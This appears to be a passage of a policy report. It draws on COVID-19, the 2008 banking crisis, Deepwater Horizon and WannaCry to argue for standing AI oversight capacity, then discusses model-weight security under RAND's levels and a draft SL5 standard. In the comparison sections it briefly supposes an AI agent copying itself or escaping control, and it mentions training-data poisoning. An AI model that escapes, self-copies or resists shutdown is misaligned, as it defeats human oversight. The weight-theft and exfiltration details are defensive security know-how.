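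In June 2019, an advisory committee recommended that the government buy 20 million gowns. The responsible board discussed the idea in October and started the purchase in February 2020, and delivery followed later that month. The decision took eight months but the purchase took only a few weeks, so gowns could be stockpiled quickly, provided that somebody ordered them while the market was calm.

The government had relied on "just-in-time" contracts, under which suppliers promised to deliver in an emergency, and officials checked every six months that they could. But by March, every country wanted the same goods at once, most of those goods came from China, and the suppliers failed to deliver. Build time can thus be weeks for the first buyer and many months for the fiftieth, so a planner who estimates it from a quiet year will underestimate it.

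Some NHS managers resorted to ordering gowns on Amazon with their own credit cards. Between February and July 2020, the health department ordered 32 billion items of protective equipment, of which 2.6 billion reached front-line organisations in that period. Hallett credits officials with eventually obtaining what the crisis required, but almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion that the UK's governments spent on protective equipment was wasted.

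Hallett's recommendations include emergency training, with annual refreshers, for at least 20% of the staff who buy healthcare equipment, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Ordinary lead times have hardly improved, and in April 2025 gloves ordered for the stockpile still took a year to arrive.

### Ventilators and the staff to run them

A mechanical ventilator breathes for a sedated patient whose lungs are failing. The NHS had no inventory of its ventilators when the pandemic began, so officials used a survey to estimate that it had between 6,000 and 8,000. Their estimates of how many patients would need one varied widely. The figure was up to 59,000 on 12 February, 90,000 in early March, 17,500 on 24 March and 6,200 by 8 April, according to Wired-GOV's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response*.

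Most of the new ventilators arrived too late for the first wave, and the NHS did not need them. The number available rose from 9,600 in early March to 13,200 in mid-May, according to the National Audit Office's *Readying the NHS and adult social care in England for COVID-19*. The government missed its targets of 18,000 by the end of April and 30,000 by the end of June, and reached 30,000 on 3 August. By then it had spent £569 million, according to BBC News' *Coronavirus*. Health Business reports that all but 2,150 of the ventilators it had bought were still in a Ministry of Defence warehouse that autumn. The purchase was reasonable given what officials knew in March, because a shortage would have meant deaths, but better information would have saved much of the money.

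A ventilator is also of little use without people who can run it. The NHS was short of critical care staff before the pandemic, and illness and isolation then kept some of them off work. It moved people from other departments, recruited new staff and invited retired staff back. That was not enough, and at the end of March 2020 the NHS had to change its staff-to-patient ratio, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*. Even if the government had found 90,000 ventilators in March, hospitals probably could not have staffed most of them.

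Beds increased much faster. In the month from mid-March 2020, the NHS raised the number available for COVID-19 patients from 12,600 to 53,700, partly by discharging other patients and postponing planned operations. Nationally, COVID-19 patients never outnumbered these beds. The beds were in existing, staffed wards, and reassigning them left less capacity for other care. Planned treatment in March was already 24% lower than a year earlier, although the reorganisation had barely begun.

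### Vaccines and the RECOVERY trial

Vaccines are the best evidence that governments can create something new during a crisis. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and British hospitals began vaccinating the public on 8 December. Earlier vaccines had typically taken about a decade to develop. The Inquiry estimates that vaccination saved 450,000 lives in England alone, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*.

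Emergency money was responsible for part of this speed. A developer normally waits for one trial to succeed before paying for the next, and delays building a factory until the end, because most vaccine candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed, which the United States launched in May 2020 with about $10 billion, paid companies to overlap these steps and to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. The British government also funded development at its own risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* lists that decision among the reasons for success, together with the work of a temporary Vaccine Taskforce and new methods at the medicines regulator. Money could remove these delays because fear of losing money had caused them. (Pfizer, which supplied the first doses, took a large advance order from Warp Speed but no development funding.)

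The science behind the vaccines was much older than the pandemic. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that instructs cells to make a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it provoked less of a damaging immune reaction. Research on MERS had shown how to hold the spike, the protein on a coronavirus's surface, in the shape that best trains the immune system. Researchers at Oxford had already tested a MERS vaccine in people, using the same carrier virus as their later COVID-19 vaccine. All these teams could put the new genetic sequence into a design they already had. Moderna's first volunteer was injected on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after the genome was published.

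It is hard to say how much time the earlier research saved. Chinese companies also had vaccines in use within the year, made from killed virus, a method far older than mRNA. So no single line of research was indispensable, but all of these vaccines relied on methods that already existed. By 2020, researchers had spent more than thirty years and a great deal of money on an HIV vaccine and still did not have one, because they had not solved the scientific problem. The Inquiry likewise warns that an effective vaccine against a future disease may take years.

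RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19, began even faster. Its organisers at Oxford enrolled their first patient in March 2020, nine days after drafting the plan. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, already supported research staff in hospitals across the country, so the organisers did not have to recruit and train staff in every hospital. The Inquiry called this infrastructure critical, according to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre's *Rapid development of Oxford COVID vaccine and set-up of RECOVERY trial praised* (2026).

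By June the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals already had the drug, so doctors could use it straight away. Many trials elsewhere recruited too few patients to produce clear results. The NIHR had built its network for research on every kind of disease, so it was useful for one that nobody had predicted.

### Whether measured preparedness predicted results

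An inquiry into a disaster can nearly always find a preparation that somebody neglected, so one way to check whether preparation made a difference is to compare many countries. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how ready they were for an epidemic. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, and both then suffered badly in the pandemic.

Early studies suggested that the scores were useless or worse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the Index, and a similar assessment called the Joint External Evaluation, with deaths per million people up to July 2020. The correlations were weak, at 0.31 and 0.37. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means that countries with higher scores had more deaths.)

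Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between index score and COVID-19 death rate in the main European Union countries and the United Kingdom was 0.52 early in the pandemic. It had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021, when countries rated better prepared had lower death rates. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the early result to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier epidemics in the high-scoring countries. Countries with good laboratories also identify more of their COVID-19 deaths, which makes them look worse than countries that miss them.

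*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* makes the corrections one at a time, holding national income constant. The table shows the difference in death rates associated with each 10% difference on the Index, 300 days after a country's first reported case.

| Measure of deaths | Difference per 10% on the Index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
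| Reported deaths | 3% more | 7% fewer to 14% more |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% fewer | 17% fewer to 4% more |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 10% fewer | 19.5% fewer to no difference |

At 100 days the fully corrected difference was larger, at 16%, as one would expect if preparation matters most before less prepared countries have had time to catch up. Scores for detecting outbreaks had the strongest link, with 27% fewer deaths for each 10% increase in score. This evidence is modest, because the fully corrected range at 300 days still includes no difference, the corrections depend on estimates of unrecorded deaths, and well-governed countries may both score well and handle a pandemic well for other reasons. The Index also could not be used to predict that its top-ranked country would send out a faulty test.

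### The pattern and its limits as evidence about AI

The times below are from the start of a piece of work to the first useful result, or to a stated target.

| Capacity | Time taken | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| First authorised commercial test in South Korea | 8 days from the request to manufacturers | Emergency approval rules and willing companies |
| RECOVERY trial | 9 days from draft plan to first patient | Research staff in hospitals |
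| Fourfold increase in beds for COVID-19 patients | 1 month | Wards and staff doing other work |
| Working CDC test kit | Under 2 months from the genome | A federal laboratory, with no second source |
| 30,000 ventilators | About 5 months | Manufacturers, but no inventory and too few trained staff |
| Vaccine for the public | 11 months from the genome | Years of coronavirus and vaccine research |
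| Tracing 80% of contacts in England | Not achieved 5 months after launch | Small specialist teams |

Spending explains little of the difference between these times. RECOVERY cost a tiny fraction of what NHS Test and Trace did. The quickest results came where people extended or redirected something they were already doing, under rules that already allowed it. Emergency money helped most where financial risk caused the delay, as with vaccine factories, and least where there was a shortage of trained staff or nobody had kept the necessary records. A government that wants to expand its AI oversight quickly in a crisis should therefore have at least a small team already doing the work, with the data and contacts that a larger one would need.

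The comparison with AI is imperfect, and some of the differences weaken the case for early preparation. AI oversight needs few manufactured goods, and others can easily copy a good test of a model's abilities once it is written, so the shortages of gowns and ventilators are a poor guide. A vaccine trial also has to wait until enough volunteers have caught the disease, whereas an evaluation team can run a test on a model thousands of times in an afternoon. The experience of the critical care wards, the missing ventilator inventory and the faulty test kit seems more relevant, because AI oversight also depends on skilled people, good records and reliable tests.

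In other ways COVID-19 was an easier case than an AI crisis might be. A vaccine that arrived after eleven months still saved hundreds of thousands of lives, whereas responders might have only days to deal with an escaped copy of an AI model. Political support also came quickly once hospitals began to fill, and Parliament passed emergency legislation within a week. An AI failure may at first be visible only to the company where it happens, so much of the available time could pass before a government knew it needed to build anything.

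## What the 2008 banking crisis, Deepwater Horizon and WannaCry add

During the pandemic, governments mostly ran short of goods and trained people. A response can also fail even when the right tool or plan exists, if nobody has the legal power to use it, nobody has practised using it, or the people in charge decide against it. The 2008 banking crisis, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack show how this happens. The oil industry has also since measured how much faster it could respond with equipment built in advance.

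### A tool and the authority to use it

A bank makes loans that last for years with money that its creditors can withdraw in days. If they all withdraw at once, even a sound bank runs out of cash. A central bank can prevent this by lending to the bank against its assets, and in 2008 central banks did so almost immediately. On Sunday 16 March the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, announced that it would lend to investment banks, which do not take ordinary deposits and normally had no access to its loans, and it began lending the next day. The legal power dated from 1932, and the Fed had made no loans under it since the 1930s. But the Fed regularly lent to ordinary banks, so it already had the staff, the accounts and the methods for valuing a borrower's assets.

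Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, failed six months later. When an ordinary American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over, usually on a Friday evening, and customers can use their accounts again by Monday. The FDIC's staff knew how to wind down a bank, but they had no authority to do so with an investment bank. Officials spent a weekend in September looking for a buyer, and when the last one dropped out, Lehman filed for bankruptcy and the panic spread around the world. Congress created the authority to wind down such firms in July 2010, 22 months later.

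Fed officials have said that they also could not legally lend to Lehman, because it had too few sound assets to secure a loan. The economist Laurence Ball argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that Lehman had enough sound assets and that officials chose not to lend. Even if he is right, officials still lacked the legal power to close the firm in an orderly way.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a crisis may open the way to agreements that were out of reach before. Legislatures can also move fast when they are frightened. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund on 3 October 2008, about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, but Lehman's creditors had given officials only a weekend to act.

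By early 2009 investors could not tell which large American banks were solvent. In February, regulators announced a "stress test" of the 19 largest. They asked each bank to estimate its losses in the same hypothetical deep recession. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts then checked the estimates against the banks' records and compared them across banks. On 7 May the regulators published the results for each bank. Ten banks together needed about $75 billion more capital, and the Treasury stood ready to supply whatever they could not raise. The exercise took only twelve weeks because the agencies already employed the examiners, many of whom had worked on these banks for years, and already had the right to inspect the banks' records.

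The same agencies had supervised the same banks before the crisis without seeing how large the losses would be, so having a standing team does not guarantee that anyone will ask it the right question in time. The team's answer can also be wrong. European regulators had trained examiners too, but their July 2010 stress test passed Ireland's two largest banks, and by November Ireland needed an international rescue.

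AI oversight has no equivalent of central bank lending, which helps almost any bank that is short of cash. Banks ask for these loans, whereas an AI company might prefer to deal with a problem quietly. Bank examiners work with accounting rules that took generations to develop, while AI evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. A first full inspection of the leading AI companies would therefore probably take more than twelve weeks, even with experienced staff.

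### Building the tool while the oil flowed

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well, nearly 5,000 feet below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico, and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and the well flowed for 87 days. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes how BP, the well's operator, tried to close it. Money was no constraint. One contractor recalled that if a team needed a part and "you couldn't jump the line, they bought the machine shop".

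Apart from closing the valves already on the well, BP's only proven method was to drill a second well into the first from the side. The executive in charge expected this to take about 100 days, so engineers looked for something quicker.

| Attempt | Date in 2010 | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of the well | 21 April to 5 May | Equipment already in place | Failed |
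| Containment dome | 7 May | A dome for shallow-water leaks | Ice-like crystals blocked it |
| Tube inserted into the broken pipe | 16 May | New device | Collected about 22,000 barrels in nine days |
| "Top kill", pumping in heavy mud and debris | 26 to 28 May | Standard industry procedure | Failed |
| Loose-fitting cap | 3 June | New device | Collected nearly 15,000 barrels a day |
| Capping stack, a smaller blowout preventer that seals the well | Fitted by 12 July, closed on 15 July | New device based on familiar valves | Stopped the flow |

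Engineers wasted some of this effort because they had bad information. The rig's owner, Transocean, had changed the plumbing of the blowout preventer without properly recording it, and engineers spent nearly ten days trying to operate the wrong valve. Until late May, the government's official estimate of the flow was 5,000 barrels a day, but the actual flow was around 60,000. BP's head of engineering told the commission's staff that the top kill was unlikely to work above 15,000 barrels a day, and several government scientists now think the flow was too strong for it.

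Building the cap took only part of the 87 days. BP's engineers discussed a tight-fitting cap within a week of the blowout. But after the top kill failed, they feared that the well had burst underground and that sealing the top would force oil out through the seabed, where it would be nearly impossible to contain. They set the idea aside and didn't begin serious planning until mid-June. If a finished capping stack had been ready in April, BP could have moved much sooner, but someone would still have had to decide whether the well could withstand the pressure.

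Meanwhile the government had to learn how to supervise BP. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had at most five people overseeing the work in Houston. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings on his list. When senior officials asked two employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. On 10 May President Obama told the energy secretary, the physicist Steven Chu, to form a team. Its scientists, including several from the national laboratories, took what the commission's staff call "a crash course in petroleum engineering". By late May they were questioning the substance of BP's plans, and from 19 June BP had to submit each containment decision for review.

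The Deepwater Horizon response is good evidence that a government can improvise oversight during a crisis, in about five weeks. The government relied on national laboratories that already employed large numbers of scientists and engineers, and the leak lasted long enough for them to catch up. Until then, BP set the strategy more or less alone.

### From 87 days to five

After the spill, oil companies formed two non-profit organisations to keep equipment ready for the next one. Few capping stacks existed in 2010, according to *Interior Has Strengthened Its Oversight of Subsea Well Containment* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. By 2012 both organisations had several, which they stored onshore near the Gulf, tested periodically and reserved for spills. The newest could withstand 15,000 pounds per square inch and work 10,000 feet down. The Interior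 Department reviews a company's containment plan before it allows drilling, which gives companies a reason to keep paying. One of the organisations, the Marine Well Containment Company, had more than $1 billion invested in its system by about 2013, according to the trade magazine E&P.

In February 2011 the same organisation estimated that its first system would take two to three weeks to deploy in full (Dittrick, 2011, *MWCC tests interim deepwater containment system*). In the first full-scale drill of the capping stack, in July 2012, crews moved a 100-ton stack nearly 200 miles out to sea, lowered it almost 7,000 feet and attached it to a dummy wellhead, according to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), one of the agencies that replaced the old regulator. They took just under five days to latch it on, according to The Maritime Executive's *BSEE Completes Deepwater Containment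 Capping Stack Drill*. Two companies repeated the exercise in May 2023. One finished in a little over three and a half days and the other in just over four and a half, based on the times in BSEE (2023).

Preparation thus replaced a wait of nearly three months with an activation time of under five days. A real blowout would be harder, with wreckage to clear and oil pouring out. The 2012 drill was also only partly a surprise, because the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise* had announced that it would happen that summer. But preparation now also covers the question that delayed BP in June 2010, which was whether the well could survive being capped. Companies check this with a software tool before drilling, and by early 2012 they had strengthened at least 12 well designs as a result. This work probably cost far less than the capping stacks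 and may be as valuable.

Oversight capacity has to be maintained even as interest fades. BSEE's director ordered the 2023 drills partly because experienced people in industry and government had left since 2012. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, dated November 2026, covers spill preparedness in general and finds that BSEE had met its target for high-value unannounced exercises once in seven years. BSEE also has fewer staff, and its rules for spill response plans date from 1997.

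Capping stacks suit wells because the fittings are largely standard and engineers have studied in detail how one well failed. AI has had no accident on that scale to learn from, and next year's models may behave differently from this year's. An oil well also stays in place and does not respond to attempts to close it, whereas an AI agent might copy itself elsewhere. The closest equivalent to a capping stack may therefore be a way to cut off data centres' power and network connections, which change more slowly than the models they run.

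### A plan and a rehearsed plan

On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding a ransom. In England it locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and at 595 GP practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

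In March, two months before WannaCry, Microsoft had released a patch for the operating system on most NHS computers. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, told trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to install it, but many did not. NHS Digital could not compel them, even though it had inspected the security of 88 trusts and none had passed. As with Lehman, officials had the tool but lacked the authority. The health department also had no formal way to find out which trusts had followed the advice.

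On the day of the attack, officials created a check that asked every provider to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or, if WannaCry had already struck, repaired the damage. The check took less than a day to set up and would have been useful during the previous two months, but nobody with authority had acted on the warnings. The patch protected a machine only if it was installed before WannaCry arrived, so even a few hours was too long for the first hospitals hit.

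The department had a plan for a cyberattack that set out national and local roles, but it had not tested the plan at local level. The first trusts reported problems late in the morning. NHS England's emergency team heard at 1:06 pm, and the organisation declared a major incident at 4 pm. Officials did not settle until 6:45 pm that NHS England would lead the response. In the meantime, staff were telephoning NHS England, NHS Digital and the police. Many trusts had lost their email or switched it off as a precaution, so national bodies struggled to reach them. Local staff shared news over WhatsApp on their own phones, which worked well. Some uninfected trusts shut down their systems because nobody had told them what to do. One realistic rehearsal would probably have exposed the problems with email and leadership.

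BP's experience suggests that rehearsing a response helps. Nobody had tried the containment dome at that depth, and it clogged with crystals while crews were still moving it into place. BP had no plan for dealing with crystals at that stage. Before fitting the capping stack, BP ran through the whole operation on land and practised removing bolts from a length of broken pipe on the seabed. The installation went without incident, and the executive in charge thought it was the best-run operation of the whole effort. The capping stack was a different device with different risks, though, so its success can't be credited to rehearsal alone.

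The NHS was also lucky. On the Friday evening Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed WannaCry trying to contact an unowned web address and registered it. The program stopped locking computers if the address answered, which Hutchins later said he had not known when he registered it. The National Audit Office counted 21 more trusts whose systems contacted the address without being locked, though some of those contacts may have come from security staff investigating. Without the registration, WannaCry would have kept spreading, and if all 21 trusts were infected, it would have locked out 55 trusts instead of 34.

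The day of the week helped too, because GP practices mostly close at weekends. This gave technicians two days to work, and by Sunday evening 44% of practices had installed the necessary patches. Although the attack ended largely through luck, emergency care continued mainly because the NHS had prepared. NHS England followed its established procedures for major incidents in putting emergency care first, and 20 of the 25 infected acute hospital trusts kept treating emergency patients all weekend.

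WannaCry followed fixed instructions and used a weakness that Microsoft had already repaired. An AI agent could look for another way in, and responders could not count on finding an off switch by accident, as happened with WannaCry. AI is easier to deal with in one respect, because a company can correct a model it hosts for all its customers at once, without waiting for 236 organisations to act. It cannot do that for a model whose weights people have downloaded.

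### A capacity and the willingness to use it

After 2008, governments agreed that the largest banks should have resolution plans, which set out how to close or restructure a failing bank so that its shareholders and creditors bear the losses. In a bail-in, the authorities cancel some of the bank's debts or turn them into shares. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), from the Financial Stability Board, a body of central bankers, regulators and finance officials from major economies, describes the failures of early 2023 as the first real test of these arrangements on a larger scale. The largest of those banks was Credit Suisse. The Swiss authorities had a plan for it and the legal power to carry it out, but over a weekend in March they instead arranged for its larger rival UBS to buy it.

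Swiss officials judged that a merger would disrupt the financial system less than carrying out Credit Suisse's resolution plan, according to The Asian Banker's *Some lessons for crisis management from recent bank failures*. The plan would have needed less public support but imposed losses on a wider group of creditors. Two American banks had failed the week before, and nobody had tried a bail-in on a bank of this size and reach. Because a buyer was available, officials did not have to test the plan. Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, later told a newspaper that it was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

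The board concluded that the episode showed the system was sound, because the plan gave the Swiss an "executable alternative", as Starling Insights' *FSB Reports on Credit Suisse Rescue* (2023) quotes it. The board was judging its own work, since it had set the international standards for such plans. It also acknowledged that the choice raised questions, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). Still, an official who can walk away from a deal is in a stronger position to negotiate. The Swiss also used some of what regulators had prepared. They wiped out a class of bonds whose contracts allowed for this in an emergency, which absorbed a large part of the losses. They had to improvise too, using emergency powers that let the central bank lend to Credit Suisse under a government guarantee.

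Officials at the Macondo well came close to a similar reversal on the day they closed the capping stack. They had agreed beforehand to reopen the well within six hours if the pressure was below 6,000 psi, to keep it closed for the full 48-hour test if the pressure was above 7,500, and to wait up to 24 hours if it was in between. The reading was just over 6,600. After an hour and a half of discussion, Chu's science advisers concluded that oil was leaking underground and that BP should reopen the well. Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, then reminded the decision-makers that they had foreseen this result and agreed to wait. Overnight Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, used a colleague's phone photo of the pressure graph to find an explanation that required no significant leak, and the well stayed closed.

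The officials could wait because they had worked out in advance how much leakage they could accept. Their geologists had calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to escape underground before oil broke through the seabed, and they had set a limit of 20,000. The leak the advisers feared, about 3,500 barrels a day, would have reached less than a fifth of that limit overnight. Without the agreed limit, the officials would probably have reopened a sound well.

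Officials deciding whether to shut down a widely used AI model could face a choice like the one Swiss officials faced over Credit Suisse. A shutdown would be drastic and untried, and it would hurt many businesses at once. A milder option, such as a promise from the company to watch the model closely, would be tempting, but unlike the UBS merger, it might leave the danger in place. A threshold agreed in advance could help officials act. However, the engineers at Macondo were watching a single pressure reading, on gauges accurate to within 2 psi, and no comparable gauge exists for whether an AI system is still under control.

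## Protecting model weights from theft

Security for model weights helps only until somebody copies the file. The thief can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can pass copies to others. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, and a government can shut down only the copies it can find and reach. A capping stack, by contrast, would have helped on any of the 87 days that oil flowed from the Macondo well. Because weight security can't undo a theft, it has the clearest claim of any oversight capacity to come first.

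A developer may get no warning that its model weights have been stolen, because the thief copies them and leaves the original in place. The developer cannot recover the stolen copy. However, a stolen model loses value as developers build better ones, and the thief needs enough advanced chips to run it.

Stealing a model's weights is much worse than gaining access to the model, because a developer can cancel an access key but can't disable a stolen copy. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key worked on several Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which the contractors could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security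 blog's commentary on the company's own document.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking into buildings. It also introduced the scale that most people in the field now use, which has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
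|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The last step is large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attacker to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and they can use secret access that their government has built up over decades.

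In 2024 RAND estimated that reaching SL5 would take at least five years, with help from national security agencies. A company that started immediately could therefore have reached it in 2029 at the earliest.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, citing security reviews and two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The newspaper said misuse of the companies' systems could be catastrophic (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3.

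Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. The objection has some merit because a company may have defences that outsiders cannot see, but it may also have hidden weaknesses.

But Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its protections had sophisticated insiders out of scope, as well as state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. Its protections did cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. This description roughly matches SL3, and it comes from people who do have access to the internal systems.

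The same report lists ten controls, including a cap on how fast data can leave the network, approval by two people for access to weights, physical security keys, and hourly logins for the most privileged accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The controls are mainly software settings and office rules. A company could probably introduce most of them within weeks, which makes them the part of weight security that it could improvise in a crisis.

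Anthropic also expects its model weights to become harder to protect, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises why. The company keeps adding computing sites from providers whose security varies. AI models are improving attackers' skills faster than defenders can adapt. And as the company closes easier ways of copying its models, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

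### What makes SL5 slow

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to write a standard that companies can follow to reach the top security level. Contributors to the draft include the head of security at OpenAI and a deputy head at Anthropic, though the Task Force does not claim that they endorse all of it. In the first version, dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues focus on requirements that companies must plan for years ahead because these "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

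They mainly have in mind a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. An SL5 network has no connection to the internet, so the company could not serve customers from it, but it would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

**Buildings.** The draft borrows from the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, with interlocking double doors at every entrance and no windows unless safety codes require them. A skilled eavesdropper can work out what a computer is processing from the faint radio signals it gives off and the disturbances it causes in its power supply, so builders must shield the rooms and filter the power. The racks that run protected models need a second shield that cuts most signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth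 of their power.

Every cable, pipe and air duct has to pass through this shielding, so the shielding should be part of the original design. Adding it to a working data centre would probably mean taking the chips out of service. Some existing sites may be suitable for conversion, but somebody has to survey them first.

In many data centres, a hacker who takes over the computer that controls an AI chip can also access the data on the chip. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect model weights even when that computer is compromised. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them internally and encrypt its results before passing them on. It would run only code with an approved digital signature, and chips would check each other's identity before exchanging data. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do part of this, but they rely on the main processor to isolate their memory.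 Commercial designs also do not cover physical attacks on the chip.

Engineers need years to develop such features and must include them before the design goes to the factory. A buyer who asks after that has to wait for a later generation of chips. Buyers also have little bargaining power because few companies make this hardware, as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). A company may be able to protect itself without relying on the chip-makers by running only programs that it has checked for leaks, both individually and in combination, but this would make the engineering more complicated.

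Under the draft, the weights sit in smaller enclosures inside the isolated network, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At one gigabit per second, a thief could send out two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second, it would take about six months, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing.

A company can install such a limit quickly, but adapting to it takes longer. Companies increasingly train a model across several sites, which exchange enormous amounts of data. Under the draft, any data above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives, which may make this kind of training impractical. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that any long-distance connection can be secured against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. A company that depends on several sites would have to find another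 training method or put enough chips in one place.

The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and they must always go in pairs. Anyone else, including a technician repairing a cooling pump, needs an escort from that level the whole time. A company therefore has to vet enough people at that level to cover every shift before it can run the site properly.

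In private vetting, candidates would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, but the company could check their answers only against sources it may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this is good enough against a foreign intelligence service. If it is not, companies may need a new law that lets the government help, and getting it through a legislature would add another slow step.

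**Supply chains.** A spy agency can tamper with equipment before the company receives it. Under the draft, companies would assess suppliers and their subcontractors, inspect parts for signs of tampering, and test a sample of chips before accepting the rest. Some of this has to happen while the parts are being made and shipped, because an inspector who opens a finished machine may find a suspicious component but cannot determine who handled it on the way.

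Training data needs similar checks, because an attacker can plant text or code that later makes a model misbehave. Nobody can reliably detect such material when a sophisticated attacker has hidden it. The draft requires companies to fund research on the problem, but as with the HIV vaccine, funding does not guarantee a solution by a given date.

The US government is also working on guidance, but it has left much of the slow work for later. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, covers the computing environment (access, management, computation and data storage) and leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and personnel to a related initiative. NIST took comments until 25 September. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, although the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier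 NIST publications have become conditions of government contracts. FAI found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, so companies must treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own rules. If a company waits for official rules before ordering a secure building, the building will be finished later.

### Six months against 60 to 90 days

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives a range of three to six months. The Task Force does not expect companies to work under SL5 restrictions now. By the target date, a company would have the shielded buildings, protected chips and a core of vetted staff, but could otherwise work much as it does today until it decided to activate SL5. It would presumably spend the six months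 after that decision moving models and people into the secure sites, cutting connections and adapting software to the stricter rules.

Six months may still be too long to activate SL5. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, as part of a wider plan for legislation. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model, according to EconoTimes. If a company decided to activate SL5 on the day such a wait began, the model would usually start work before the security was ready.

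| Length of the wait | Gap if activation takes 90 days | Gap if activation takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 76 days | 166 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | None | 90 days |

One remedy is to decide earlier, based on a forecast of the model's capabilities. The company would then sometimes pay for SL5 and find that the model was not unusually capable. Another is to wait until the security is ready, however long that takes. This is safer, but a company with close competitors would be reluctant to accept it unless they had to wait too.

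The comparison also makes the six-month target look better than it is, because the weights are worth stealing before training ends. Developers save checkpoints during a long training run so that they can restart after a fault, and FAI points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. A thief who took one from the final weeks would have most of the finished model's capabilities. For full protection, a company would have to activate SL5 before the later part of the training run, so it would have to decide months before anyone could test the finished model.

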